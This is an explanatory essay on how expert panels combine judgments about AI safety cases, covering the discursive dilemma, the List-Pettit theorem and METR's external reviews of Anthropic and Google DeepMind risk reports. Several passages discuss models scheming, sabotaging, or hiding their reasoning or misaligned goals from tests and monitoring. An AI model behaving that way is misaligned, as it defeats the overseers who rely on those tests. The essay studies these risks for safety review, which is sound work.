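# What is lost when expert panels aggregate judgments about AI system safety

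## How expert panels judge the safety of AI systems

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, often ask a group of experts whether a system is safe enough to use. Experts disagree, so someone has to combine their answers into a single verdict, number or ranking. Judgment aggregation theory studies how groups can combine judgments on questions that depend on one another. Its central puzzle is that two ordinary ways of counting the same votes can give opposite verdicts, even when every voter reasons correctly.

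Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that could help someone carry out a serious attack. It argues for release by claiming that the model's safeguards resist skilled misuse and that monitoring catches what gets through. Three outside reviewers agree that the system is safe if both claims are true and unsafe otherwise, but they disagree about whether the claims are true.

| | Safeguards resist skilled misuse | Monitoring catches what gets through | System is safe |
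|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the premise-based method, the panel decides each premise as a group and derives the conclusion from those decisions, and here it would approve the system. Under the conclusion-based method, each expert reaches a conclusion alone and the panel combines only the conclusions, and here it would reject the system two to one. The experts' opinions are the same in both cases. This is a discursive dilemma, where majorities on the premises imply a conclusion that a majority rejects.

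Each premise of a safety argument can have majority support even when most of the panel rejects the conclusion, because the majorities can consist of different people. In a panel of three, reviewers 1 and 2 may trust the safeguards and reviewers 1 and 3 the monitoring, so that only reviewer 1 trusts both. With more premises, there may be no reviewer who accepts them all. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, although every premise has a two-to-one majority. Similarly, if ten reviewers each rejected a different one of ten premises, every premise would have nine supporters, and a panel that decided by voting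 on each premise would approve a system that all its members think unsafe.

The premise-based method has looked like the reckless one so far because the company's argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion holds only if all its premises hold. In a disjunctive argument, the conclusion holds if at least one premise holds. Suppose the company argues instead that either layer of defence would be enough without the other. Suppose also that reviewer 1 now distrusts both layers, while the other two reviewers keep their opinions. A majority then rejects each layer, so the premise-based method blocks the system, although two of the three reviewers consider it safe.

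### From appeal courts to a general problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces early versions of the puzzle to Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The present literature grew out of work on courts by the American law professors Kornhauser and Sager. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they imagine a defendant who asks three appeal judges to overturn a conviction on two grounds, a coerced confession and improper jury selection. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore think the trial was unfair, but if the court votes on each ground separately, both grounds fail two to one and the conviction stands.

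The conviction is sound only if the confession and the jury were both in order, just as the AI system is safe only if the safeguards and the monitoring both work. Kornhauser and Sager thought the result unfair to the defendant, since two of the judges would have reversed the conviction if they had decided alone. They also saw some merit in voting ground by ground, because it encourages a court to develop coherent law on confessions and on juries.

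Their article also distinguishes between voting to express preferences and voting to make judgments. A parent who asks children to choose between the cinema and miniature golf is interested in the preferences themselves. Stewards at a horse race who rule on whether one jockey cut off another are making judgments. There is a right answer, so at least one of two stewards who disagree is wrong, and the disagreement gives each a reason to think again. A safety panel is much more like the stewards, so a method for combining its members' views should tend to lead to correct conclusions about the system, and fairness to the members matters less, if at all.

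In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed that the judges discuss matters such as whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences of the outcome are, and then take a "metavote" on which method to use. On a safety panel, a reviewer who has seen the table above knows which verdict each method gives, so the metavote could easily become a vote on the system.

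The philosopher Philip Pettit called this problem the "discursive dilemma" and argued that it arises in any group that must take a common position on several connected questions, not only in courts. He and Christian List then asked whether a voting rule other than simple majority could avoid it.

### The List-Pettit theorem

The theorem concerns a group that must judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. List and Pettit look for a rule that turns the members' judgments into a group judgment and meets four conditions.

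The aggregation rule must work for any combination of expert judgments, as long as each expert's own judgments are complete and consistent. List and Pettit call this universal domain. The rule must treat experts alike (anonymity), so that the result stays the same if two reviewers swap opinions. It must also treat propositions alike (systematicity). The panel's answer on a proposition depends only on how the experts voted on that proposition, and two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer. Finally, the result must be complete, with an answer to every question, and consistent, meaning that the panel never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

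No rule can satisfy all of these conditions. The three-reviewer table contains most of the proof. Two reviewers accept the safeguards premise, two accept the monitoring premise, and two accept that the premises do not both hold. Since each proposition has two supporters, and the rule ignores who they are and treats all propositions alike, the panel must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both premises hold, because it has not accepted the denial. But that implies that the safeguards work, which the panel has also not accepted. For a larger panel with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add experts in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who rejects everything, so the three propositions still have equal support. For an even number, they construct a tie between a claim and its denial.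 The proof does not assume majority voting, so a panel cannot avoid the problem by requiring two thirds or three quarters instead of one half.

Real panels do reach verdicts, which means that each of them gives up one of the four conditions.

A panel can give up universal domain by talking until its members' views align, even if they don't fully agree. List and Pettit cite a result of List's that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be ordered so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The three reviewers cannot be ordered this way, but they could be if reviewer 3 came to doubt the monitoring too. The order would then run from reviewer 1, the most trusting, through reviewer 2 to reviewer 3, the most doubtful. The majority would agree with reviewer 2 on every question, concluding that the safeguards work, the monitoring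 does not, and the system is unsafe. However, nobody can promise in advance that discussion will make such an ordering possible.

A panel can give up anonymity by letting one person decide, which List and Pettit compare to the authority that company directors hold. A milder step, such as giving the specialist in monitoring two votes, would not be enough to escape the dilemma. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees, who dropped anonymity, kept the other conditions, and found that only dictatorships remain. Weighting experts by their skill may be a good idea for other reasons, but it does not remove the dilemma unless one expert outweighs everybody else.

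A panel that adopts the premise-based method gives up systematicity, because it votes on the premises and ignores the vote on the conclusion. The method works only if the members can agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that no independent mark distinguishes them. One reviewer may conclude that a system is safe because its safeguards and monitoring are strong, while another may be so sure the system is unsafe that they infer a flaw in either the safeguards or the monitoring.

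Some rules don't decide each proposition solely by the votes on it, yet still rank no claim above another. List describes distance-based rules, which choose the consistent set of answers that differs least, in total, from those the members gave. For the three reviewers, this produces a three-way tie, because each reviewer's row in the table differs from the other two rows in a total of four answers, while rejecting everything differs from the three rows in a total of five.

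A panel's judgments are incomplete when it leaves some questions unanswered. List notes that the conclusion-based method has this result because the panel adopts a verdict but takes no position on the premises. A panel that requires a large majority also leaves questions unanswered. With two premises and one conclusion, any threshold above two thirds guarantees consistency. In a panel of three, that means unanimity, but the three reviewers don't all agree on any question, so they would neither approve nor reject the system. According to List, requiring a large majority leads to stalemate and gives small minorities a veto.

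The panel's last option is to give up consistency and report all three majority results: the safeguards work, the monitoring works, and the system is unsafe. List and Pettit doubt that anyone could act on such a set of judgments.

Panels can still combine their judgments despite List and Pettit's impossibility theorem. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) interprets such theorems as meaning that there are too many possible methods rather than none. Each method may give a different answer, so somebody has to choose among them. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no judgments. List and Pettit treat degrees of confidence as a separate problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to a panel that works with probabilities. One commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the theorem and expert panels, called probabilities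 "the obvious solution" but conceded that a smaller inconsistency remains.

### Safety cases and defeaters

The company's argument in the example is a small safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and traces their spread to car making, healthcare and high-rise building. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since made safety cases part of their safety frameworks.

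*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models.) In practice, a safety case is structured as a tree, with one claim at the top, the sub-claims that support it below, and claims that rest directly on evidence at the bottom. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template about cyberattacks, whose top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting sub-claims are that the system would give attackers no additional help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Both must hold, as in the argument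 the three reviewers assessed, so the same dilemma can arise.

Feakins and colleagues object that a template of this kind supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence alone and omits the argument that should connect the two. This matters for a panel because reviewers cannot vote on a step that nobody has written down. They also object that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished system at release, whereas older industries start the case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. They warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

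A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or an inference in a safety case. One defeater for the monitoring premise might be that an attacker can split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers assigned to find flaws in the reasoning. A developer can answer a defeater by changing the system, the safety case or both.

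Defeaters are also the part of the reviewers' thinking that the table leaves out. Reviewer 2 presumably has a particular monitoring failure in mind, and reviewer 3 a particular way around the safeguards. Each problem would need its own fix, but a tally of yes and no answers includes neither problem, whichever way the panel counts.

### Who sits on the panels, and who decides

Some panels review one company's safety case or risk report, as the evaluation group METR has done for Anthropic. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, the danger that a model covertly pursues its own aims. A researcher who co-wrote *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) led a review of that case. Such reviewers give advice, but the company's executives decide whether to release the model, and Barrett and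 colleagues (2025) note that these executives may have limited technical background. A regulator could also use the case to check whether the company meets its legal duties. A business that buys the model must then make its own decision about using it. The 2026 paper gives the example of a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. It proposes that whoever is accountable for such a decision should record what they do and do not understand about the safety case, in a form that others can test. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have designed the tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

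In structured expert elicitation, a panel follows a set procedure to gather and combine experts' estimates where data are scarce, producing probabilities or rankings. One common form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others'. One Delphi study of AI risk drew on 272 experts. A panel may assess a whole class of dangers or a single claim within a safety case. Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with language models, partly so that others could reproduce the estimates. Officials, funders or a company's risk managers then consider the panel's figures alongside other information and make the decision.

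Scientific panels issue agreed reports on the state of the evidence, and the United Nations has set up such a panel for AI. These reports usually cover a type of system or a type of harm, seldom one product, and governments decide what to do about the findings. Panel members generally settle the text by discussion, with few or no formal votes. This fits Slavkovik's observation that outside the courts people seem to prefer talking until they reach a consensus "one way or another", by means that are not necessarily fair or democratic.

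There are four main views on how any of these panels should reach its result. Supporters of the premise-based method want the panel to vote on each step of the argument and accept the conclusion that follows, so that its verdict always agrees with its stated reasons. Supporters of the conclusion-based method want each expert to weigh the whole case and the panel to count only the final verdicts, because experts who doubt different steps may still be right that the system is unsafe. Supporters of pooling, which combines experts' probabilities into one by a fixed rule such as the mean, think a yes-or-no verdict discards too much of what an expert believes. Others want the panel to leave its disagreement unresolved and report it, with the reasons on each side, to the people who must decide.

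## The case for voting on each step of the argument

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), Pettit defends the premise-based method on the grounds that outsiders affected by a group's decision can challenge it only if they can learn the reasons for it and dispute them. If a panel votes on its premises and accepts whatever follows from them, an outsider who shows that one premise is false has given the panel a reason to change its verdict. A panel that votes only on the conclusion may have no shared reasons to dispute, and Pettit calls such a group "inherently unconversable". The company in the earlier example could ask why the panel rejected its system and learn that most reviewers trust the safeguards and most trust the monitoring.

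He also points out that the result of a conclusion vote depends on how many members accept each reason and how far those majorities overlap. An outsider can argue about the reasons but not about the overlap. But the overlap matters for a safety panel, because it consists of the reviewers who think the system is safe.

Pettit expects premise votes to make members more careful too. A reviewer who only has to say whether a system is safe can more easily hide a prejudice about the company, and has little reason to study the other premises after finding one to reject. Pettit also thinks premise votes give a group a better chance of being right for the right reasons. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz later studied this question of accuracy.

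### A board that reviews one model after another

Many panels agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit argues that they too will face the dilemma sooner or later. Any group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and eventually its past judgments will imply an answer to some new question. Most members may prefer a different answer. He imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September about all other spending. If the party votes on each question separately, it may promise to spend more on everything without raising taxes, even though each member has a coherent budget in mind.

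A standing review board could have the same problem. Suppose the three reviewers assess three models from one company in a year, all with the same safeguards and monitoring. Everyone agrees that the first model is safe if and only if the safeguards work, and the second if and only if the monitoring works. The third model is more capable and needs both to be safe. As before, reviewer 2 distrusts the monitoring and reviewer 3 distrusts the safeguards.

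| | March: model needs safeguards | June: model needs monitoring | September: model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Reviewer 2 | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Reviewer 3 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Board | Approve | Approve | Reject |

If the company asks which layer to fix before trying again, the board has no answer. Suppose a fourth model arrives in December and needs only the safeguards. The March decision implies that the safeguards work. The September decision implies that at least one layer fails, and since the board decided in June that the monitoring works, the faulty layer must be the safeguards. The board therefore has precedents for both approving and rejecting the model, although no reviewer has changed their mind or made a mistake in logic.

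Pettit argues that a group with a record like this can't pursue its purpose effectively and will lose the respect of members and outsiders, so it has to make its judgments consistent as a group. It can't always do so by withdrawing an old judgment, because then nobody could rely on its decisions. It must therefore often use its old judgments to settle new questions. In the example, the board would have to approve the third model in September, against the opinion of two of its three members.

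For a safety board, that last step is doubtful. The board could remove the contradiction just as well by keeping the September rejection and withdrawing one of its approvals. Pettit accepts that groups will sometimes do this and objects only to making it a habit. Withdrawing the March approval might force the company to take the first model off the market, but the board would at least have to declare which layer it no longer trusted. That seems better than releasing a more dangerous model that most of the board thinks unsafe. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) reply to Pettit that in such cases a group can be rational about its reasons or about its outcomes, but not about both. If they are right, the board needs another argument for putting its premises before its verdicts.

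Precedents about AI also go out of date quickly. According to its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the models it develops before the next round of tests also lack that capability. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that the company's safety case assumes to be weak. They want the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. A review board could attach a similar condition to every premise it accepts, so that a later board would know when it could reopen the question.

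### How a safety case carries confidence upward

Safety engineers already let premises determine conclusions, much as Pettit recommends. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues applied it in 2025 to the template about cyberattacks. One claim in their example is that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the company shuts the model down within one day after that. These steps total seven days only if no time passes between them, so Assurance 2.0 requires the company to state that assumption as a separate claim, which reviewers can then challenge.

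Reviewers don't vote separately on the top-level claim. They treat a low-level claim as true if the evidence for it is weighty enough. If someone raises a defeater and nobody resolves it, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. This is stricter than majority voting on premises, because one unresolved defeater blocks the case no matter how many reviewers are untroubled by it.

Published cases have been less strict about resolving defeaters. According to the 2026 review, Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case and maintained that the case would hold for the near future, but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, in their example about a robotics firm, do not resolve the concern that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. They warn that open defeaters do not show that the case will fail, because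 other safeguards may compensate for them.

Once a case has passed the logical check, reviewers can assign a probability to each of the lowest claims and to each supporting assumption. They then use one of two rules to calculate confidence in the higher claims. Under the product rule, confidence in a claim is the product of the confidences in everything it depends on. Under the sum of doubts rule, reviewers subtract each confidence from 1 to get a doubt, add up the doubts, and subtract the total from 1. The result is a lower bound on confidence in the claim, which reviewers replace with zero if it is negative.

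Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three claims about monitoring, updating and shutdown. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 0.43, while adding the doubts gives 0.7, which leaves a confidence of at least 0.3. But the branch also contains four assumptions, three about whether the evidence supports its claim and one about the absence of delays. Including all seven components lowers confidence to 0.2 under the product rule and to zero under the sum of doubts.

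Barrett and colleagues then ask how confident reviewers would have to be in each component to reach 95% confidence in the branch. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, the product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.9927. The sum of doubts rule requires 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is about 0.9929. Both round to 99.3%.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Product rule | Sum of doubts rule |
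|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. These seven components are also only a small part of a safety case. With a hundred components at 99.3% each, the product rule gives an overall confidence of about 50%, and the sum of doubts rule gives 30%.

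Barrett and colleagues caution that the result depends on the components being independent. The same budget and staff may support monitoring, updating and shutdown, so all three are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where seven components at 95% all hold or all fail together, confidence in the branch is 95%, whereas the product rule gives 70%. They apply the same caution to the sum of doubts, but that rule doesn't need independence. The chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however the components are related.

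The other caveat is that the argument is conjunctive, so every additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total confidence, and a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. By contrast, two independent arguments for the same claim, each 90% likely to succeed and each sufficient alone, would give 99% confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to adjust the figures by hand to correct for the penalty on thorough cases, which makes the result more subjective. They recommend using the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument, and mainly for less critical systems. Practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive one.

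Neither rule determines how to combine several reviewers' confidence in the same low-level claim, and Barrett and colleagues filled that gap with a panel of language models. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case declined to give an overall confidence figure because the case still had unresolved defeaters, so they graded the evidence in words. They found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on the company's tests of stealth, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in actual use. The company can see from those grades which step needs better evidence, which it couldn't learn from a single percentage for the top-level claim.

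### Who writes the premises

Whoever divides an argument into premises can influence the verdict. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* cited the political maxim that "if you control the agenda, it doesn't matter how people vote". Suppose the company in the three-reviewer example had submitted a single premise, that its defences as a whole stop skilled misuse, instead of separate claims about safeguards and monitoring. Only reviewer 1 would accept it, and the panel would reject the system. When the claims are separate, each of the other two reviewers rejects only one, so both pass.

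Splitting a premise tends to have the opposite effect when reviewers multiply probabilities. A reviewer who would give the single premise 95% may also give each half 95%, which lowers the product to about 90%. Critics call the general version of this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A company that wants approval therefore has a reason to present many premises to a panel that votes and few to a panel that multiplies. Barrett and colleagues mention that industry committees might one day standardise some arguments, including the claims and evidence that each requires. If a committee decided how to divide an argument before any company applied, companies would find it much harder to tailor their premises to the panel.

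Panelists can't vote on a premise that nobody has written down. Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm through scheming only if it had both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human, and that it lacks at least one of these. The stealth requirement comes from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so it should also stop an AI that is no stealthier than the people it has stopped.

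The external reviewers considered this little more than an intuitive analogy and found counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without anyone hiding anything. A panel that voted only on whether the model was stealthy and whether it was aware could have answered both questions correctly and still missed this flaw in the argument.

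One reply is to write down a completeness claim, which asserts that an argument has covered all the relevant cases. Barrett and colleagues include such claims in their checklist for developers. A reviewer whose worry doesn't fit any of the listed premises can then vote against the completeness claim. That helps, but a reviewer can't judge whether anything is missing without thinking about the whole case, so the vote on completeness begins to resemble a vote on the conclusion. Some omissions, such as the hazards of an attack nobody has imagined, also can't be identified in advance. The cyberattack template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release.

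Another reply is to appoint people to search for missing premises and defeaters. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution both argue one-sidedly and their biases partly cancel out. They suggest that a developer's own team should attack its case first, then colleagues who did not work on it, and then outsiders. They cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

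The review of Google DeepMind's case shows that this approach is useful but slow. Its six members tried to show that the system was unsafe. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and later two of them checked every step of the argument. The review took about four person-months, which is a long time for a company in a hurry to release a model. The team also worked mainly from published material and had little contact with the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information as well.

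Even with full access, outside reviewers may have only an advisory role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy in which the company promised to seek input from external experts. Under that policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether to deploy a model, then informed the board and the company's oversight trust. Under an arrangement like this, a challenger can propose a new premise, but the company decides whether to consider it.

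### Strategic votes and narrow majorities

A reviewer may also vote against a premise they believe. If reviewer 2, who doubts only the monitoring, also votes against the safeguards, that premise fails two to one and the panel rejects the system, which reviewer 2 thinks is the correct verdict. The official record will then list weak safeguards as the reason, although only reviewer 3 thinks they are weak, and the company may spend months repairing the wrong layer. A conclusion vote doesn't create this temptation, because reviewer 2 can vote that the system is unsafe.

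Dishonest voting is a serious problem for Pettit, since his argument depends on outsiders being able to trust the reasons the group gives. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, proved that deciding whether a member can gain from a dishonest vote under the premise-based method is NP-complete, which means no known procedure solves every large instance quickly. They warn against relying on such results to prevent dishonest voting in practice, and a reviewer with two premises and two colleagues can find the dishonest vote in seconds.

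Making reviewers explain their votes would be more useful. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it and the assumptions behind them. A dishonest vote would be much harder to defend if reviewer 2 had to describe a specific flaw in the safeguards that colleagues could check.

Under majority voting, a premise that passes by one vote also counts as settled. The same commenter objected that the method rounds each result to true or false and then reasons from "fictitious values". This rounding can cause errors even when the panel is unanimous. If every reviewer is 90% sure of each of seven independent premises, they will all vote for every premise and the panel will approve the system, even though each reviewer should think there is only a 48% chance that all seven are true, as the table above shows.

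Some newer methods keep more of this information. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. In *Certus* (2025), a language for describing confidence in safety arguments, a defeater can lower confidence in a claim by degrees, and users write their own rules for deriving confidence in a claim from confidence in what supports it. But this gives the people who write the rules some of the power that would otherwise belong to those who write the premises, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

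A panel that prefers to vote can require more than a simple majority for each premise and reject the system if any premise falls short. Pettit suggests something similar for the defendant with two grounds of appeal. He writes that if the worst error is to deny a new trial to someone who deserves one, the court might dismiss a ground only when every judge rejects it. By the same reasoning, a safety panel might dismiss a danger only when every reviewer does. The three reviewers would then reject the system, because each layer has one doubter.

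The majority needed on each premise rises with the number of premises. To guarantee that most of the panel accepts every premise of a conjunctive argument, the doubts about all the premises must add up to less than half the number of panel members, because each doubt could come from a different person. With two premises, each therefore needs more than 75% support. With seven, each needs more than about 93%, which means unanimity on any panel of fewer than fifteen people. Such a panel would never approve a system that most of its members thought unsafe, but one member's doubt about one premise would be enough to reject a system that everyone else thought safe.

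## The case for voting on the conclusion

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to deploy it. Supporters of the conclusion-based method want the panel to answer that question directly, because majority approval of each step in the safety argument does not help the victims if the model later causes a disaster. Under this method, a reviewer's doubt about one premise matters only as far as it changes that reviewer's opinion of the whole system. A reviewer who finds one step weak may still think the system safe for other reasons. If the panel instead required near-unanimity on every premise, the same doubt would become a veto.

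Reviewers who each reach a conclusion alone can also account for how their doubts combine. They can reject an argument if each premise seems likely but they find it too doubtful that all are true, and they can be more lenient if they think the premises are likely to be true or false together. Separate votes on the premises reflect neither judgment. The company also has less to gain from splitting or merging its premises, because the panel votes on the same question either way.

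People can often agree on a verdict without agreeing on a theory. Two researchers may disagree about why AI models sometimes deceive their users and still agree that a particular model is too weak to do much damage. If a panel had to settle the theory first, it might not finish before the developer released its next model.

### Knowledge that the written argument omits

Experts may also know things that the company's argument leaves out. The evaluation group METR has encountered this several times since 2025 while reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models. METR grades each major claim on whether the company gives enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. To agree, METR must believe that evidence "in this report or from other sources" strongly supports the claim. It can therefore accept a conclusion even when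 it criticises the company's argument for it.

Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research low for the time being, and that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed with the claim about the model's abilities and with the conclusion, but marked the step between them "Uncertain". A model might greatly speed up AI research while people still chose the direction of that research, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields did.

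On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Evidence from after the model's release changed its mind. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating any dangerous field.

Suppose every member of a panel held METR's opinions. The panel could not conclude that the risk was very low under the premise-based method, because it would not have accepted the step that leads there, but it would accept that conclusion unanimously under the conclusion-based method. If METR was right about the risk, voting on the conclusion gives the better answer. The three reviewers in the earlier example could not have been in this position, since they all agreed that the system was safe only if both premises were true. In real safety arguments, the conclusion seldom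 depends so strictly on the premises, and it can be true even if the argument for it is bad.

A panel that votes on premises could add the missing evidence as a new premise. That would work for METR's test results. It is harder when a judgment comes from long experience with similar models, because the expert may find it difficult to write that experience down as a claim others can check.

What a panel should judge also depends on its purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. A panel applying that standard to the case about automated research should have rejected the case, because METR thought the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. A regulator who wants companies to understand their own models needs to know whether the argument is good, even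 when the model is safe.

Letting the conclusion depart from the argument can also make a verdict more cautious. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The blogger thezvi approved of the change in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and thought there was enough uncertainty to justify "low" even for a reader who accepted the company's main claims. A rule that derived the rating mechanically from those claims would have kept it at "very low".

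However, outside knowledge helps a panel only if one of its members has it. As The Next Web also reported, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people could access those platforms. The company's February report did not consider them as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since changed the report's rating from "very low" to "low". Experts voting on the conclusion in February would have made the same mistake unless one of them knew about the gap.

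### What "the reviewer agrees" leaves out

METR's reviews show what a panel would lose by recording only the verdicts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR also agreed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It doubted that Anthropic's tests could rule out those dangers as firmly as the company believed.

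Anthropic (2025) announced that METR and an internal review team both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but raised doubts about the argument and evidence "in some places". This summary is fair, but readers could not tell from it that some of the doubts were about the tests themselves.

Asking about the reasons also improved the report. METR asked how training might have affected the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic first answered that the effect was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that this answer might be wrong and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. A reviewer who only had to approve or reject the conclusion might never have asked about the effect of training.

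METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) follows a similar pattern. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. For three of the eight ways in which sabotage might occur, METR only mostly agreed with Anthropic, because the case against each relied on those tests. The table compares this review with those from October and May.

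| METR's review | Conclusion it accepted | A supporting claim it doubted | Other support for its agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low | The model cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks ("mostly agree") | Experience with earlier models |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | The model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests ("uncertain") | Weeks of public use without major incidents |
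| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low ("uncertain") | METR's tests and months of public use |

The last column matters a great deal for the next decision, because a company cannot point to weeks of safe public use on the day it releases a model. METR's agreement in March and May was good evidence that Opus 4.6 posed little risk, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic could have known this at release. The August report also covered an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release, so the company could not expect evidence from public use to fill gaps in its argument. Someone who knew only that METR had agreed twice might trust the same kind of argument again, without noticing that part of its support was missing.

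Even METR's grades for the reasoning depend partly on the verdict. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. It found no critical issues in May, but added that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and called some of the issues critical if the answers had not been reassuring enough. So the same flaw can get a milder grade when other evidence suggests the model is safe. A reader who sees no critical issues can infer that METR accepts the conclusion, but not that the company's argument is sound.

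Anthropic published its August 2026 report without an external review. The company's oversight trust could have requested one but had not. METR later reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions when the company checked it.

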